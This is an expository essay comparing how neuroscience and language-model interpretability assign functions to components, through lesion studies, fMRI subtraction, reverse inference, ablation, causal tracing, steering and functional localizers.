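The American psychologist Karl Lashley revived Flourens's view in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), this time with measurements. He removed different amounts of cortex from different places in rats' brains and counted the errors they made in mazes. Rats that had lost more cortex made more errors, especially in the harder mazes, but which part they had lost made little difference. Lashley concluded that maze learning depends on the cortex as a whole.

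Critics pointed out that a rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements. If four areas each handled one of these senses, and losing any one added ten errors, removing any two would add about twenty. The total would depend on how much cortex was missing, not where, even though each area was specialised and "maze learning" was a single name for several abilities.

Lashley's own experiments with a simpler task fit this objection. Rats that had learned to choose the brighter of two doors lost the habit when he damaged the visual area at the back of the cortex, but they could relearn it. Damaging the cortex in rats therefore produced evidence for localization in one task and against it in another.

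### The revision of Broca's area

Broca's area kept its reputation as the seat of speech for more than a century. The evidence from patients was less precise than the name suggested, because strokes follow the blood vessels and usually damage several neighbouring parts at once. Broca also preserved his patients' brains rather than cutting them open, and could therefore describe only the surface damage. In 2007, an MRI study of two of these brains found extensive deeper damage. According to *An Atypical Presentation of Motor Aphasia*, Broca's former intern Pierre Marie had already denied that Broca's area has any role in producing speech, and blamed damage to Wernicke's area and to structures deep in the brain.

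In *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome*, Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effects of damage to neighbouring parts of the brain. They studied 134 people who had had a stroke in the left frontal lobe at least three months earlier. Each person described a picture of a complex scene for a minute, and the researchers scored the words, grammar and speed. They then tested whether damage to each of nine regions predicted the score, allowing for the total size of the damage and the time since the stroke.

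The score depended on damage to the white matter, the brain's connecting fibres, around a bundle called the arcuate fasciculus, and not on damage to Broca's area. People with damaged fibres and a mostly intact Broca's area did worse than people with a damaged Broca's area and mostly intact fibres, which suggests that the fibres do more than connect Broca's area to the rest of the brain.

Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues did not study the first three months after a stroke, and they accept that Broca's area has a role in normal speech. Losing the area may well impair speech until the rest of the brain adjusts. Neurosurgeons objected that the study neglected evidence from electrical stimulation. Lorca-Puls, Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues (2021) maintained in *Reply* that damage to Broca's area does not affect speech in the long term.

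Fedorenko and Blank (2020) describe another difficulty in *Broca's Area Is Not a Natural Kind*. They argue that Broca's area contains at least two subregions, which probably carry out different computations. One belongs to a network specialised for language, and the other to a network involved in many kinds of demanding tasks. A statement about "the function of Broca's area" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the subregion.

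Much of the support for this comes from scans of 40 people by Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*. They looked for places that were more active when a person read sentences than lists of made-up words, and for places that were more active for the made-up words, which were harder to remember. At least nine in ten people had both. Between 13 and 16 people then did each of six further tasks, such as mental arithmetic and remembering locations. Activity in the sentence subregion hardly differed between the hard and easy versions of most tasks, though in part of it activity did differ for remembering digits and for one test of self-control. The other subregion was more active for the hard version of nearly every task. A stroke in this area will usually damage both subregions, which may be why Broca's patients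 have such a mixture of symptoms. Fedorenko told MIT News that "perhaps we shouldn't even be talking about 'Broca's area'".

Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, propose a language network as a replacement. It includes areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond to speech, writing and sign language. These areas are active both when people produce language and when they understand it, so the proposal drops the old division that assigned production to Broca's area and comprehension to Wernicke's area. Fedorenko and her colleagues locate the network separately in each person from its responses, because its exact position varies and researchers have disagreed for years about the borders of Broca's and Wernicke's areas.

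The new name has its own critics, some of whom hold that language is distributed throughout the brain. Ivanova, Riès and Llorens (2025), in *Revisiting a 150-year-old conundrum on the role of Broca’s area*, describe the debate as ongoing. Broca was right that damage in this part of the brain can take away speech and leave many other abilities intact. Researchers have since revised their views on where the critical damage lies, how many parts the area contains, and whether "speech" is the right word for what those parts do.

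### The zebra finch experiment

Jackson's problem would remain even if the damage were perfectly precise. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, using zebra finches, whose males learn a courtship song and repeat it almost exactly. A small region of the finch's brain called Nif sends signals to another region, HVC, which controls the song's timing.

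The researchers temporarily silenced Nif in five birds by injecting a drug into it. The birds usually sang again within 20 minutes, but their songs were disordered and sounded like the babbling of young birds. The same dose injected slightly higher up, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the disruption did not come from the drug leaking into HVC. From this experiment alone, one might call Nif a song region.

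In five other birds, the researchers destroyed Nif permanently. When these birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were much as before. The birds had not practised in the meantime, so they could not have relearned the songs.

To find out what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. They removed enough of Nif in four of eleven birds. HVC's activity dropped at once and its pattern during song changed, but both recovered over the next few days, along with the song. HVC apparently needed its usual level of input to work until it adjusted to the loss. The researchers call such an input *permissive*. An *instructive* input would supply information the behaviour depends on. They found a similar discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex ruined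 the timing, but rats without a motor cortex could still perform the task.

*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that another area may take over the job of a permanently damaged one. Recovery therefore does not always mean that the damaged area was permissive. For example, electrical stimulation of either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus makes an animal's eyes jump. *Methods matter* recounts that an animal that loses one of these areas has trouble moving its eyes only for a while, but an animal that loses both has lasting trouble. Someone who removed only one area from each animal and waited for it to recover might conclude that neither area was involved in eye movements.

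### Ablation in language models

Ablation, which means removing or zeroing a component of a network to see what changes, avoids several of these difficulties. A researcher can remove one component and leave its neighbours intact, whereas Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues could not separate two parts of the arcuate fasciculus because strokes nearly always damaged both. Even experimenters who silence an animal's brain tissue on purpose have to compromise, as *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* explains. If they silence too much, they exaggerate the area's importance, and if they miss some of it, the remainder may be enough for the task. Language model researchers also don't have to wait for patients, because they can run the same model on a million texts with and without the component, and they know exactly what the model did before the ablation.

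The problem with the finches also arises in language models. Suppose that a component's output is 10 on recipes and 12 on all other text, and that later layers work properly only when it is close to 11. Setting the output to zero would disrupt the later layers on every text, and the model might write nonsense about football as well as food. A researcher who tested only recipes could easily mistake this for the loss of a cooking component. Setting the output to 11 instead would remove the information about recipes and keep the later layers in their normal range. Researchers often replace an output with an average in this way. Because the model's weights stay fixed, it does not recover over the following days as the finches did, and a badly chosen replacement value keeps disrupting it.

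Compensation can hide a component's role as well. Wang and colleagues studied how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They found that some attention heads, which move information between words, copy the name "Mary" to the end. When they removed these heads, other heads that had done little before did much of the copying instead. These backup heads responded immediately to the changed activations, so the model had not learned anything new. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Rushing and Nanda, who found that such self-repair is partial and varies between inputs.

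Researchers could remove components in pairs, as with the two eye-movement areas, but a model with 1,600 attention heads has about 1.28 million pairs and far more groups of three or more.

Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that changing a component affects the output and showing what causal role the component has. They recommend first stating the operation the component is thought to perform, then predicting which later quantities should change when it is altered and which should stay the same. If a component copies names, removing it should make "Mary" less probable but should not affect the grammar of the sentence. Flourens could have made few such predictions about a hen, but interpretability researchers can check them at every layer.

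To find where a language model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, researchers can scramble the activations for "Space Needle" so that the model gets the city wrong. They then restore the original activations one layer at a time and see which layers bring back the right answer. This method, called causal tracing, often pointed to the middle layers, and researchers used that result to justify editing facts there.

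In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit a fact. They traced facts in the model GPT-J, edited the weights of different layers to replace those facts, and compared the results. The tracing did not predict which layer would be best to edit, and edits could work well in layers where tracing had found little. The tracing was not necessarily faulty, since information about the Space Needle may pass through many layers on its way to the answer, and a researcher may be able to overwrite it at several of them. But the result counts against assuming that a fact is stored wherever causal tracing gives a high score.

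### A comparison with stroke patients

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, looked for a way to check ablation against evidence from outside the model. They started with a database of 410 people with language problems after a stroke. After excluding people with missing records, they used results from 214 people on a picture-naming test and 184 on a sentence-completion test. They sorted the mistakes into types, such as errors of meaning ("goat" for a sheep) and errors of sound ("sheeb"), and trained a statistical model to predict from them how much damage each person had in 24 regions of the left side of the brain. This statistical model explained at most 26% of the variation in damage in any region.

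They then damaged a language model with 13 billion parameters, one of its 40 layers at a time, and gave it the same tests. To damage a layer, they picked a share of its weights at random and multiplied each by 1 + ε, where ε is random noise. They fed the resulting mistakes into the statistical model, which predicted the brain damage that a person making those mistakes would likely have. They compared this prediction with the real damage of the five patients whose mistakes were most similar, and with that of five patients picked at random.

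The similar patients were the better match in 1,333 of 1,987 cases (67%) for picture naming and 1,522 of 2,228 (68%) for sentence completion, against 50% expected by chance. The median increase in correlation was small, at 0.07 to 0.08.

This result shows less about language models than it appears to. The statistical model was trained on these same patients to link damage with mistakes. Given any plausible set of mistakes, even an invented one, it should predict damage similar to that of patients who make similar mistakes. To show that the language model contributes anything, the researchers would have to run invented sets of mistakes through the same procedure and find that they do worse than the language model's. Their baseline randomised the patients instead. Fridriksson and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee a match, but they concede that one related finding, a split between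 the brain pathways linked to meaning and to sound, may come from the patients' data. Two of them have stakes in companies that hold patents on the method.

The language model's own mistakes are more informative. Errors of meaning were most common after damage to roughly layers 8 to 20, while damage to the first five layers had less effect. Errors of sound were much rarer than in people, probably because the model works with whole words and pieces of words and doesn't have to assemble sounds. Both the model and the patients sometimes gave no answer. The researchers suspect that a patient may be unable to find the word, whereas heavy damage may stop the model from generating anything.

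### Steering as a test of labels

Steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations and see how its output changes, is closer to electrical stimulation than to a stroke. Researchers have steered with dictionary features and other directions, such as the emotion vectors in Claude. Steering tests what effect a feature can have on the output, which a list of the passages that activate it most strongly does not.

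Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering results on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They used public sparse autoencoders for all 32 layers, with about 32,000 features each and labels written by another language model. A coefficient sets how strongly they add a feature, and a negative coefficient suppresses it. Some of their results were:

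| Feature label | Start of text | Normal continuation | Coefficient | Steered continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and related terms | My favorite drink is | a margarita | 2 | coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | a margarita | 5 | coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | a margarita | 6 | hot tea, then coffee |
| Tennis and related terms | My favorite sport is | baseball | 1 | soccer |
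| Tennis and related terms | My favorite sport is | baseball | 2 | tennis |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | An example for a bird is | hummingbird | 2, 5 or 10 | American robin |

Steering with coefficients between 5 and 15 also worked as expected for features labelled as regret, lists and phrases like "would have". It generally worked best in the middle layers. It tended to produce chaotic output in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

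Ronge and colleagues conclude that steering is too fragile for uses where safety depends on it. They chose their examples and did not count how often steering fails, so the study shows that failures are easy to find but not how common they are. Some of the odd results may not mean that the label is wrong. The researchers fixed the random seed and showed one continuation for each setting, and almost any small disturbance might turn "baseball" into "soccer". Adding random directions of the same size would show how often that happens.

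In their best example, steering exposed a wrong label. A feature in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee", but it was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it with a coefficient of −20 and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature apparently relates to the letters "coff", not the drink. The text that activated the feature and its effect on the output agreed with each other, but the label described neither correctly.

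Successful stimulation can still exaggerate what a feature normally does. Stimulating either eye-movement area makes the eyes jump, although the animal can manage after losing either one. Similarly, a direction may make a model write about coffee when set to twice its natural strength but hardly affect the output at its natural strength. Ronge and colleagues cite evidence from Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic that a feature's strength is a poor guide to how much removing it changes the output. To find out whether a "deception" feature does anything while a model summarises a fraud trial, researchers would have to remove it during that summary and compare the result with the original.

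## Names based on brain scans

Researchers can rarely damage or stimulate a healthy person's brain, but they can scan it while the person does a task. A functional MRI scanner measures blood oxygen, which rises where nerve cells have recently been active. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and measures all of them every second or two. The measurements show which parts of the brain are active during the task, but the person might be able to do it without some of them.

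### From a subtraction to a name

A *blob* is a patch of statistically significant activity on a brain-scan map. To produce one, researchers ask volunteers to do two tasks, such as looking at faces and looking at houses. They average the signal in each voxel during each task, subtract one average from the other, and divide the difference by its uncertainty. Then they colour in every voxel where the result is above a threshold.

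Suppose that the threshold is 3.1 and the uncertainty is 0.2 percentage points everywhere. Three voxels might give these results:

| Voxel | Rise during faces | Rise during houses | Difference | Difference ÷ uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0% | 2.9% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| C | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Only voxel B gets a colour. If its neighbours also pass the threshold, the coloured voxels form a blob, which the researchers may call a face area.

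Voxel A is the most active of the three during both tasks, and people may well need it to see faces, but the subtraction cancels it out. Voxel C also prefers faces and just misses the threshold. With four times as much data the uncertainty would halve, and C would pass. Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, point out that with enough data nearly every region responds significantly to an experimental manipulation. The edges of a blob therefore depend partly on how many people the researchers scan. (A threshold that is too lenient can also produce blobs where there is no effect at all.)

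The name depends on a further assumption, that the two tasks differ by only one mental process. Psychologists call this *pure insertion*, because it assumes that an experimenter can add the process to a task without changing the rest. Faces are rounder than houses and belong to living things, and people find them more interesting and are used to telling individual faces apart. Any of these differences could produce the blob. Adding a process can also change the others, as when people look at a face more carefully because they have to name it. Varoquaux and colleagues think that a careful design can sometimes cancel out every process but one, but that nobody could do this for the whole range of mental processes. Chatham and Badre (2014), in *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI*, note that some scanning designs don't require the assumption.

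### The fusiform face area

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, identified the best-known face area, a part of the fusiform gyrus on the underside of the brain that was more active when people looked at faces than at assorted objects. They found it in 12 of the 15 people they scanned. They then marked the area in each person and tested other explanations for its activity by running new comparisons inside it, in groups of five people, but the results did not support those explanations.

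The area responded more to two-tone pictures of faces than to scrambled versions with the same black and white patches. It responded more to faces than to houses, and more to faces with the hair hidden than to human hands. It also responded more when people matched faces than when they matched hands, though both tasks require attention. Kanwisher and colleagues concluded that the area was not simply responding to attention, to human or animate forms in general, or to the effort of telling similar things apart.

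These comparisons work like the near misses that can show whether a feature should be labeled "recipes" or "instructions". Kanwisher and colleagues also chose the region before they collected the new data to test its name. Gall's study of the errand boys did not separate these two steps.

A task that finds a region in this way is a *functional localizer*. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) defend the method in *Divide and conquer*, arguing that a few minutes of scanning will find such regions in any normal person, but that their exact location varies. A researcher who examined the same coordinates in everyone would find the face area in some people and miss it in others. Fedorenko and her colleagues locate the language network separately in each person for the same reason.

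Other researchers questioned the name and proposed that the area handles any category a person knows expertly, because parts of it are more active for birds in bird experts and for cars in car experts. In 2001, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues questioned whether the most active region is the right place to look, in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*. They showed people faces, cats, five kinds of man-made objects and nonsense pictures, and compared the whole pattern of activity across the underside of the temporal lobe.

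A pattern can contain information that is lost in an average. If shoes raise two voxels by 3 and 1, and chairs raise them by 1 and 3, the average is 2 for both, so subtracting one average from the other gives zero. But the two voxels viewed separately still distinguish shoes from chairs. Haxby and colleagues could identify the category of object a person was looking at from such patterns, even after they left out the regions that responded most to that category. Regions that responded most to one category also had distinct patterns for the others.

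This result counts against the idea that only the face area carries information about faces, or that the face area carries no other information. It is weaker evidence about how the brain uses this information. A researcher may be able to tell from activity in the face area that a person is looking at shoes, even if no other part of the brain uses that information.

### What face cells respond to

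Macaques have similar face patches, and researchers can record from single cells there. In the inferotemporal cortex, a region for recognising objects, many cells respond more to faces than to anything else. In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues recorded how such cells responded to hundreds of objects. A cell's responses to non-face objects predicted how much more strongly it responded to faces. This prediction would be impossible for a cell that responded only to faces, because it would not respond to any of the other objects.

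Face cells also prefer pictures of objects that happen to look like faces. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports that this preference comes mostly from the parts that look like eyes. In one picture, the "eye" is an egg yolk, which looks only like a yolk when seen on its own. If a yolk is enough to activate the cells, they may be responding to contrast and shape, and "face" may be a name for the things in which those shapes usually occur.

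Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found evidence for both sides of this argument in the same cells. They showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects for 150 milliseconds each. They described every picture by 60 numbers, taken from an image-recognition network called AlexNet, and worked out for each cell which weighted sum of these numbers best predicted its response:

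response ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₆₀f₆₀

The f's describe the picture and the c's are the cell's weights. If a cell treats faces like any other object, its weights should be much the same whether calculated from faces or from objects. Over the whole response, the two sets of weights were almost unrelated. For the dimension along which the pictures varied most, the correlation between the face and object weights across cells was 0.16.

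The researchers then repeated the calculation in windows of 20 milliseconds. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the two sets of weights agreed, and both favoured whatever looked more like a face. The weights for faces then changed abruptly, and the preference along the two main dimensions reversed in 62% of the cells in one face patch and 57% in another. At the same time, the cells became sensitive to finer details that distinguish one face from another. These changes did not happen when the monkeys looked at other objects.

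Shi and colleagues interpret the change as a switch from detecting a face to working out which face it is. As a check, they ran the same analysis on AlexNet's own units, which use a single set of weights by design. The weights from faces and objects agreed. Human and monkey faces reliably triggered the switch, dog faces did so less consistently, and objects that look like faces had a weaker effect.

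The name "face cell" is therefore reasonably accurate, but it covers two functions that the same cell performs within a fifth of a second, and an fMRI scanner is far too slow to separate them. In The Transmitter's *switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, the psychologist Grace Lindsay says researchers should give up strict definitions of a cell's tuning, which assume that it always responds to the same things in the same way. Evidence about function also comes from earlier work, cited by Shi and colleagues, in which stimulating the face patches distorted how faces looked but not how other objects looked.

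### Reverse inference

Kanwisher and colleagues reasoned from a task to a region, but many researchers reason in the other direction. Suppose someone solves a puzzle in a scanner and Broca's area becomes active. Other studies have found activity there during language tasks, so a researcher concludes that the person was silently talking through the puzzle. This is a *reverse inference*, from activity in a region to a mental process.

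In *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?*, Poldrack and Wagner had presented such inferences as a way for scans to contribute to psychology, with activity in a well-understood region serving as a marker for a mental process. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack described an "epidemic" of these inferences and admitted that his own papers made them too. In one of his examples, researchers scanned people who were paying to punish a cheat, saw activity in a deep brain structure called the striatum, and inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another, researchers found that the striatum of mother rats was more active when the rats were suckling their pups than when they were given cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

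As a matter of logic, the inference is invalid. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street does not prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed a car. The street is still evidence of rain, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Let L stand for "the task engages language" and A for "Broca's area is active". Then

P(L | A) = P(A | L) P(L) / [P(A | L) P(L) + P(A | not L) P(not L)]

P(L) is the *prior*, the probability before anyone looks at the scan that the task engages language. P(L | A) is that probability given that the area is active. The other two quantities are how often the area is active when the task engages language and when it doesn't.

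To estimate them, Poldrack used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 comparisons between tasks from 749 papers. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point in Broca's area and counted the comparisons with activity inside it:

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The area was active in 166/869 = 19.1% of the language comparisons and 199/2,353 = 8.5% of the others. With a prior of 50%, the rule gives

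0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

The activity raises the probability of language from 50% to 69%. Equivalently, it multiplies the odds by 0.191/0.085, or about 2.3, which is called the Bayes factor. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong.

A 50% prior is generous. Researchers usually resort to reverse inference when the task was not designed to involve the process, so that they have no strong reason to expect it. Suppose that only one in ten such tasks engages language. Of 1,000 tasks, 100 engage it, and the area is active in about 19 of those. It is also active in about 76 of the other 900. Only 19 of the 95 tasks with activity, or 20%, involve language. The same Bayes factor gives very different answers for different priors:

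| Probability of language before the scan | After activity in Broca's area |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 27% (the share of language comparisons in BrainMap) | 45% |
| 50% | 69% |

Inactivity is even less informative. The area was inactive in 81% of the language comparisons and 92% of the others, so inactivity lowers the probability that a comparison involves language only from 50% to 47%.

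Poldrack also varied the size of the cube, and the Bayes factor fell from 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide to 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. In one standard atlas, the region often equated with Broca's area has a volume of about 20,000 cubic millimetres, the same as a cube 27 mm wide. A cube that large is bound to include both subregions that Fedorenko and colleagues found there, only one of which is specialised for language.

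These counts may make Broca's area look less selective than it is. If people silently repeat words during a memory test, the comparison may be listed in BrainMap under memory, and activity that came from language counts as a false alarm. The database's categories were coarse, with only one heading each for "attention" and "reasoning". Poldrack therefore called for a detailed *cognitive ontology*, a list of the mental processes that a science of the mind assumes to exist.

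Researchers can also improve a reverse inference by raising the prior with evidence from behaviour. Greene and colleagues scanned people considering moral dilemmas and inferred from the brain activity that some dilemmas engage emotion more than others. One example is whether to push a person off a bridge to save several people. They also found that people took longer to judge such an act appropriate than inappropriate, and that the pattern was reversed for less personal dilemmas. They interpreted the delay as a sign of emotional conflict. If they were right, the behaviour already made their conclusion fairly likely, and the scan only had to strengthen it.

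### The dispute over pain in the cingulate

The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is a strip on the inner surface of each half of the brain. Researchers have linked it to pain, emotion, working memory, consciousness, detecting conflicts between responses, and noticing whatever is important ("salience"). Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, tried to determine the region's function using large-scale reverse inference.

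They used Neurosynth, a program that had collected the locations of activity and the most frequent words from 10,903 published scanning studies. Studies that used words for any of these processes tended to report activity in the cingulate. But activity in the cingulate predicted almost only the words "pain", "painful" and "noxious". They checked eight points along the strip and found significant evidence for pain at seven, for conflict at one, and for executive processing or salience at none.

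They also found that many papers may have used the name "dACC" for the wrong place. The term was most strongly linked to activity just above the strip, in an area involved in movement. Seven other anatomical terms they tried, including "amygdala" and "hippocampus", were linked to activity in the right places. Some of the disagreement about what the cingulate does may therefore have been about this neighbouring area.

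Yarkoni (2015), who created Neurosynth, argued in *Still not selective* that nothing about Neurosynth supported any of the paper's major claims. In the reply *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues, including Yarkoni and Poldrack, objected that the program counts words without determining what a study was about. "Salience", for example, has several meanings, and some authors use another name for the strip. Single-cell recordings also show that only a small minority of cells in the strip respond to pain.

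Neurosynth listed 647 studies with activity within 8 mm of one of the seven supposedly pain-selective points. Wager and colleagues then read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 and found that 12% were about pain, so taking activity at this point as a sign of pain would have been wrong for about seven in eight of these studies. Half were about cognition, and 20% were about social or emotional processes.

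Torre, Lieberman and colleagues answered in *Reply to Wager et al* (2016) that the comparison needs "fair priors". The original analysis had set the prior for every term to 50%, as if half of all studies were about pain, half about conflict, and so on. Neurosynth associated only 410 of its 10,903 studies, or about 4%, with the word "pain". Lieberman and Eisenberger had warned that a result of 0.82 would not mean an 82% chance of pain because of these priors.

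A rough calculation suggests that the two sides' figures are compatible. Going from 4% to 12% multiplies the odds of pain by about 3.5, and the same factor would raise a prior of 50% to 78%. The match is only approximate, since Neurosynth counted words while Wager and colleagues judged topics. Equal priors are reasonable for asking which word gains the most probability from activity in the cingulate, because otherwise the most popular research topics would tend to rank highest. But they are wrong for asking whether a particular person in a scanner was in pain.

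Neither figure shows that the region is selective for pain in the ordinary sense of responding to pain and little else. A factor of 3.5 is only a little higher than what Poldrack found for language in Broca's area. Lieberman and Eisenberger themselves suggested that pain might be one case of a broader class of goals related to survival. Wager and colleagues replied that this proposal seems inconsistent with selectivity for pain, and that no one- or two-word name is likely to suit a region with about 550 million neurons.

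### Gall's faculties in scanning studies

In 2010 Poldrack drew up a table that paired some of Gall's faculties with recent scanning studies, and Parker Jones and colleagues later adapted it. The table pairs the faculty of reproductive drive with studies that compared looking at a romantic partner to looking at other people and found activity in the basal ganglia, deep inside the brain. It pairs the faculty of ambition and vanity with a comparison between judging oneself and judging others, which found activity in the middle of the prefrontal cortex. Parker Jones and colleagues cite the table to argue that the psychology behind phrenology differs less from current categories than it may seem.

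The table is itself a collection of matching examples. Neuroscientists have published thousands of comparisons, so a search for Gall's 27 faculties will probably turn up something close to many of them. The locations also differ from Gall's. He was certain, for example, that the reproductive drive was in the cerebellum. And a comparison between two kinds of photograph is a much more modest finding than an innate faculty with its own organ, even if a newspaper later describes it as one in a headline.

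But the table does show that a blob on a brain scan gives little support to the mental category used to name it. A researcher could scan people while they looked at their own belongings and at other people's, subtract one scan from the other, and very likely find a significant difference somewhere. This would not show that "love of property" is a basic part of the mind, because a mixture of memory, attention and pleasure would also produce a blob. Later attempts to revise the list of mental categories start from this problem.

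### Predicting mental processes in new studies

Fodor doubted that such maps matter to psychology in any case. If the mind is somewhere north of the neck, he asked in 1999, "What exactly turns on knowing how far north?" Chatham and Badre reply that the answer depends on the theory. One theory of mental imagery holds that people imagine a scene entirely in abstract symbols, and another that they use something more like a picture. The primary visual cortex represents what the eyes see in a picture-like layout. If people need this region to imagine things, that is evidence against the purely symbolic theory. Researchers can test this with brain scans or by studying people with brain injuries, without naming a region after whatever happened to activate it.

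They also defend evidence that is merely consistent with a theory. Suppose one theory makes activity in the prefrontal cortex 70% likely during a memory task and a rival makes it 50% likely. Finding the activity slightly favours the first theory, multiplying its odds against the rival by 1.4, even though neither theory ruled out either result.

The best answer to worries about reverse inference is to test it on studies that played no part in choosing the names. Varoquaux and colleagues collected almost 7,000 brain maps from 837 people in 30 studies. They trained a program to predict which terms described each task, such as "faces", "digits", "left hand" or "calculation", and it could identify the terms for new tasks in studies they had held back. But most of these terms describe what people saw, heard or did. The studies had too few higher mental processes in common for the program to learn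 many of them, and "language" was the only such term the researchers added from a list of cognitive concepts.

Menuet, Meudec and colleagues (2022) tried a much larger vocabulary in *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*. They first trained a program on 26,000 maps labelled with 96 concepts, then tested it on 6,500 maps from a separate project, which covered 37 of the concepts. It did better than chance on 35 of the 37. After cleaning up and extending the labels, they could test the program on 51 concepts, and it beat chance on 92% of them.

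The program did well on movements, sensations, mental arithmetic, and reward and punishment. It did poorly on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, and in the first test it could not identify working memory at all. The number of training examples did not explain the difference, since some of the concepts it missed were common.

Menuet and colleagues also examined which parts of the brain the program relied on. For "face perception" it used the fusiform face area, as expected. But it identified face recognition tasks mostly by the activity that comes from pressing a button with the right hand, because that was how people usually answered. It also confused perceiving emotions with perceiving faces, because most of the available studies had tested emotion by showing faces. These are failures of subtraction, and they remain in larger databases. Adding another thousand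 studies of emotion will not separate emotions from faces if nearly all of them use faces.

The same tests show roughly how far Neurosynth can be trusted on individual studies. Such programs are often scored by the chance that they rank a map with a given concept above a map without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On the 14 concepts in both programs' vocabularies, Neurosynth scored 0.58 and the new program 0.71. Menuet and colleagues caution that Neurosynth might do better with a different vocabulary, because it was trained on thousands of terms, many of them close to the test concepts but not exact matches.

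Some names have held up well. Researchers can find the areas for moving the hands and feet, the primary visual cortex and the fusiform face area in almost anyone, and can use activity there to predict what a person is seeing or doing in a new experiment. These names mostly refer to things that an experimenter can present or observe directly. It is much harder to design two tasks that differ only in working memory, and different laboratories may mean different things by the term. "Language" has held up better than most abstract names, perhaps because researchers have tested it with speech, writing and sign language, so no single kind of input can explain the results.

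### Localizers in language models

Researchers can run the same contrasts on a language model with fewer practical difficulties. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend that interpretability researchers use methods from neuroscience, including functional localization. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and why, the steps it follows, and the parts that carry out those steps. Localization concerns the third of these. In their example, finding the units involved in deception would not establish what counts as lying for a language model, or how the model combines what it represents as true with whatever leads it to answer falsely.

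In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) tested 18 language models with the contrast that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network. They gave the models sentences and lists of made-up words, and compared the activations of each unit, or neuron. They called units "language-selective" if they responded most strongly to sentences relative to made-up words. Ablating these units severely damaged performance on language tasks, while ablating randomly chosen units did not. The selected units also matched recordings from the human language network better than random units did.

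The ablation makes this study more convincing than most brain-scan studies, which only measure activity. But random units are a weak comparison. Units with a large difference between sentences and made-up words may just be units with large activations, and removing those could disrupt later layers much as silencing Nif disrupted the finches' song. A harder test would remove units that are just as active but respond equally to both kinds of text. It is also difficult to show that the damage is specific to language. A stroke patient with severe language problems can do arithmetic on paper or play chess, but a language model has to process every question and produce every answer in language, so losing language would lower its score on nearly any test.

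Choosing the most selective units also means always finding some. If researchers take the top 1% of a model's 100,000 units, they will get 1,000 "language units", even if those units are barely selective. Kanwisher and colleagues instead required a region to reach a threshold, and they found no face area in three of their 15 people. Researchers studying language models could also set a threshold, or check that the same units rank highest with a new set of sentences.

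AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers for reasoning and theory of mind. They found specialised units in some models, with large differences between models. The usual theory-of-mind contrast compares stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated pictures. For example, after someone has moved Anna's keys from the drawer, one story says she thinks they are still there, and the other says a photograph shows them there. Both require the reader to keep track of something that is no longer true, but only the first involves a mind. Words such as "thinks" and "believes" are common in the false-belief stories and rare in the others, so a unit in a language model that responds to those verbs would be classed as a theory-of-mind unit.

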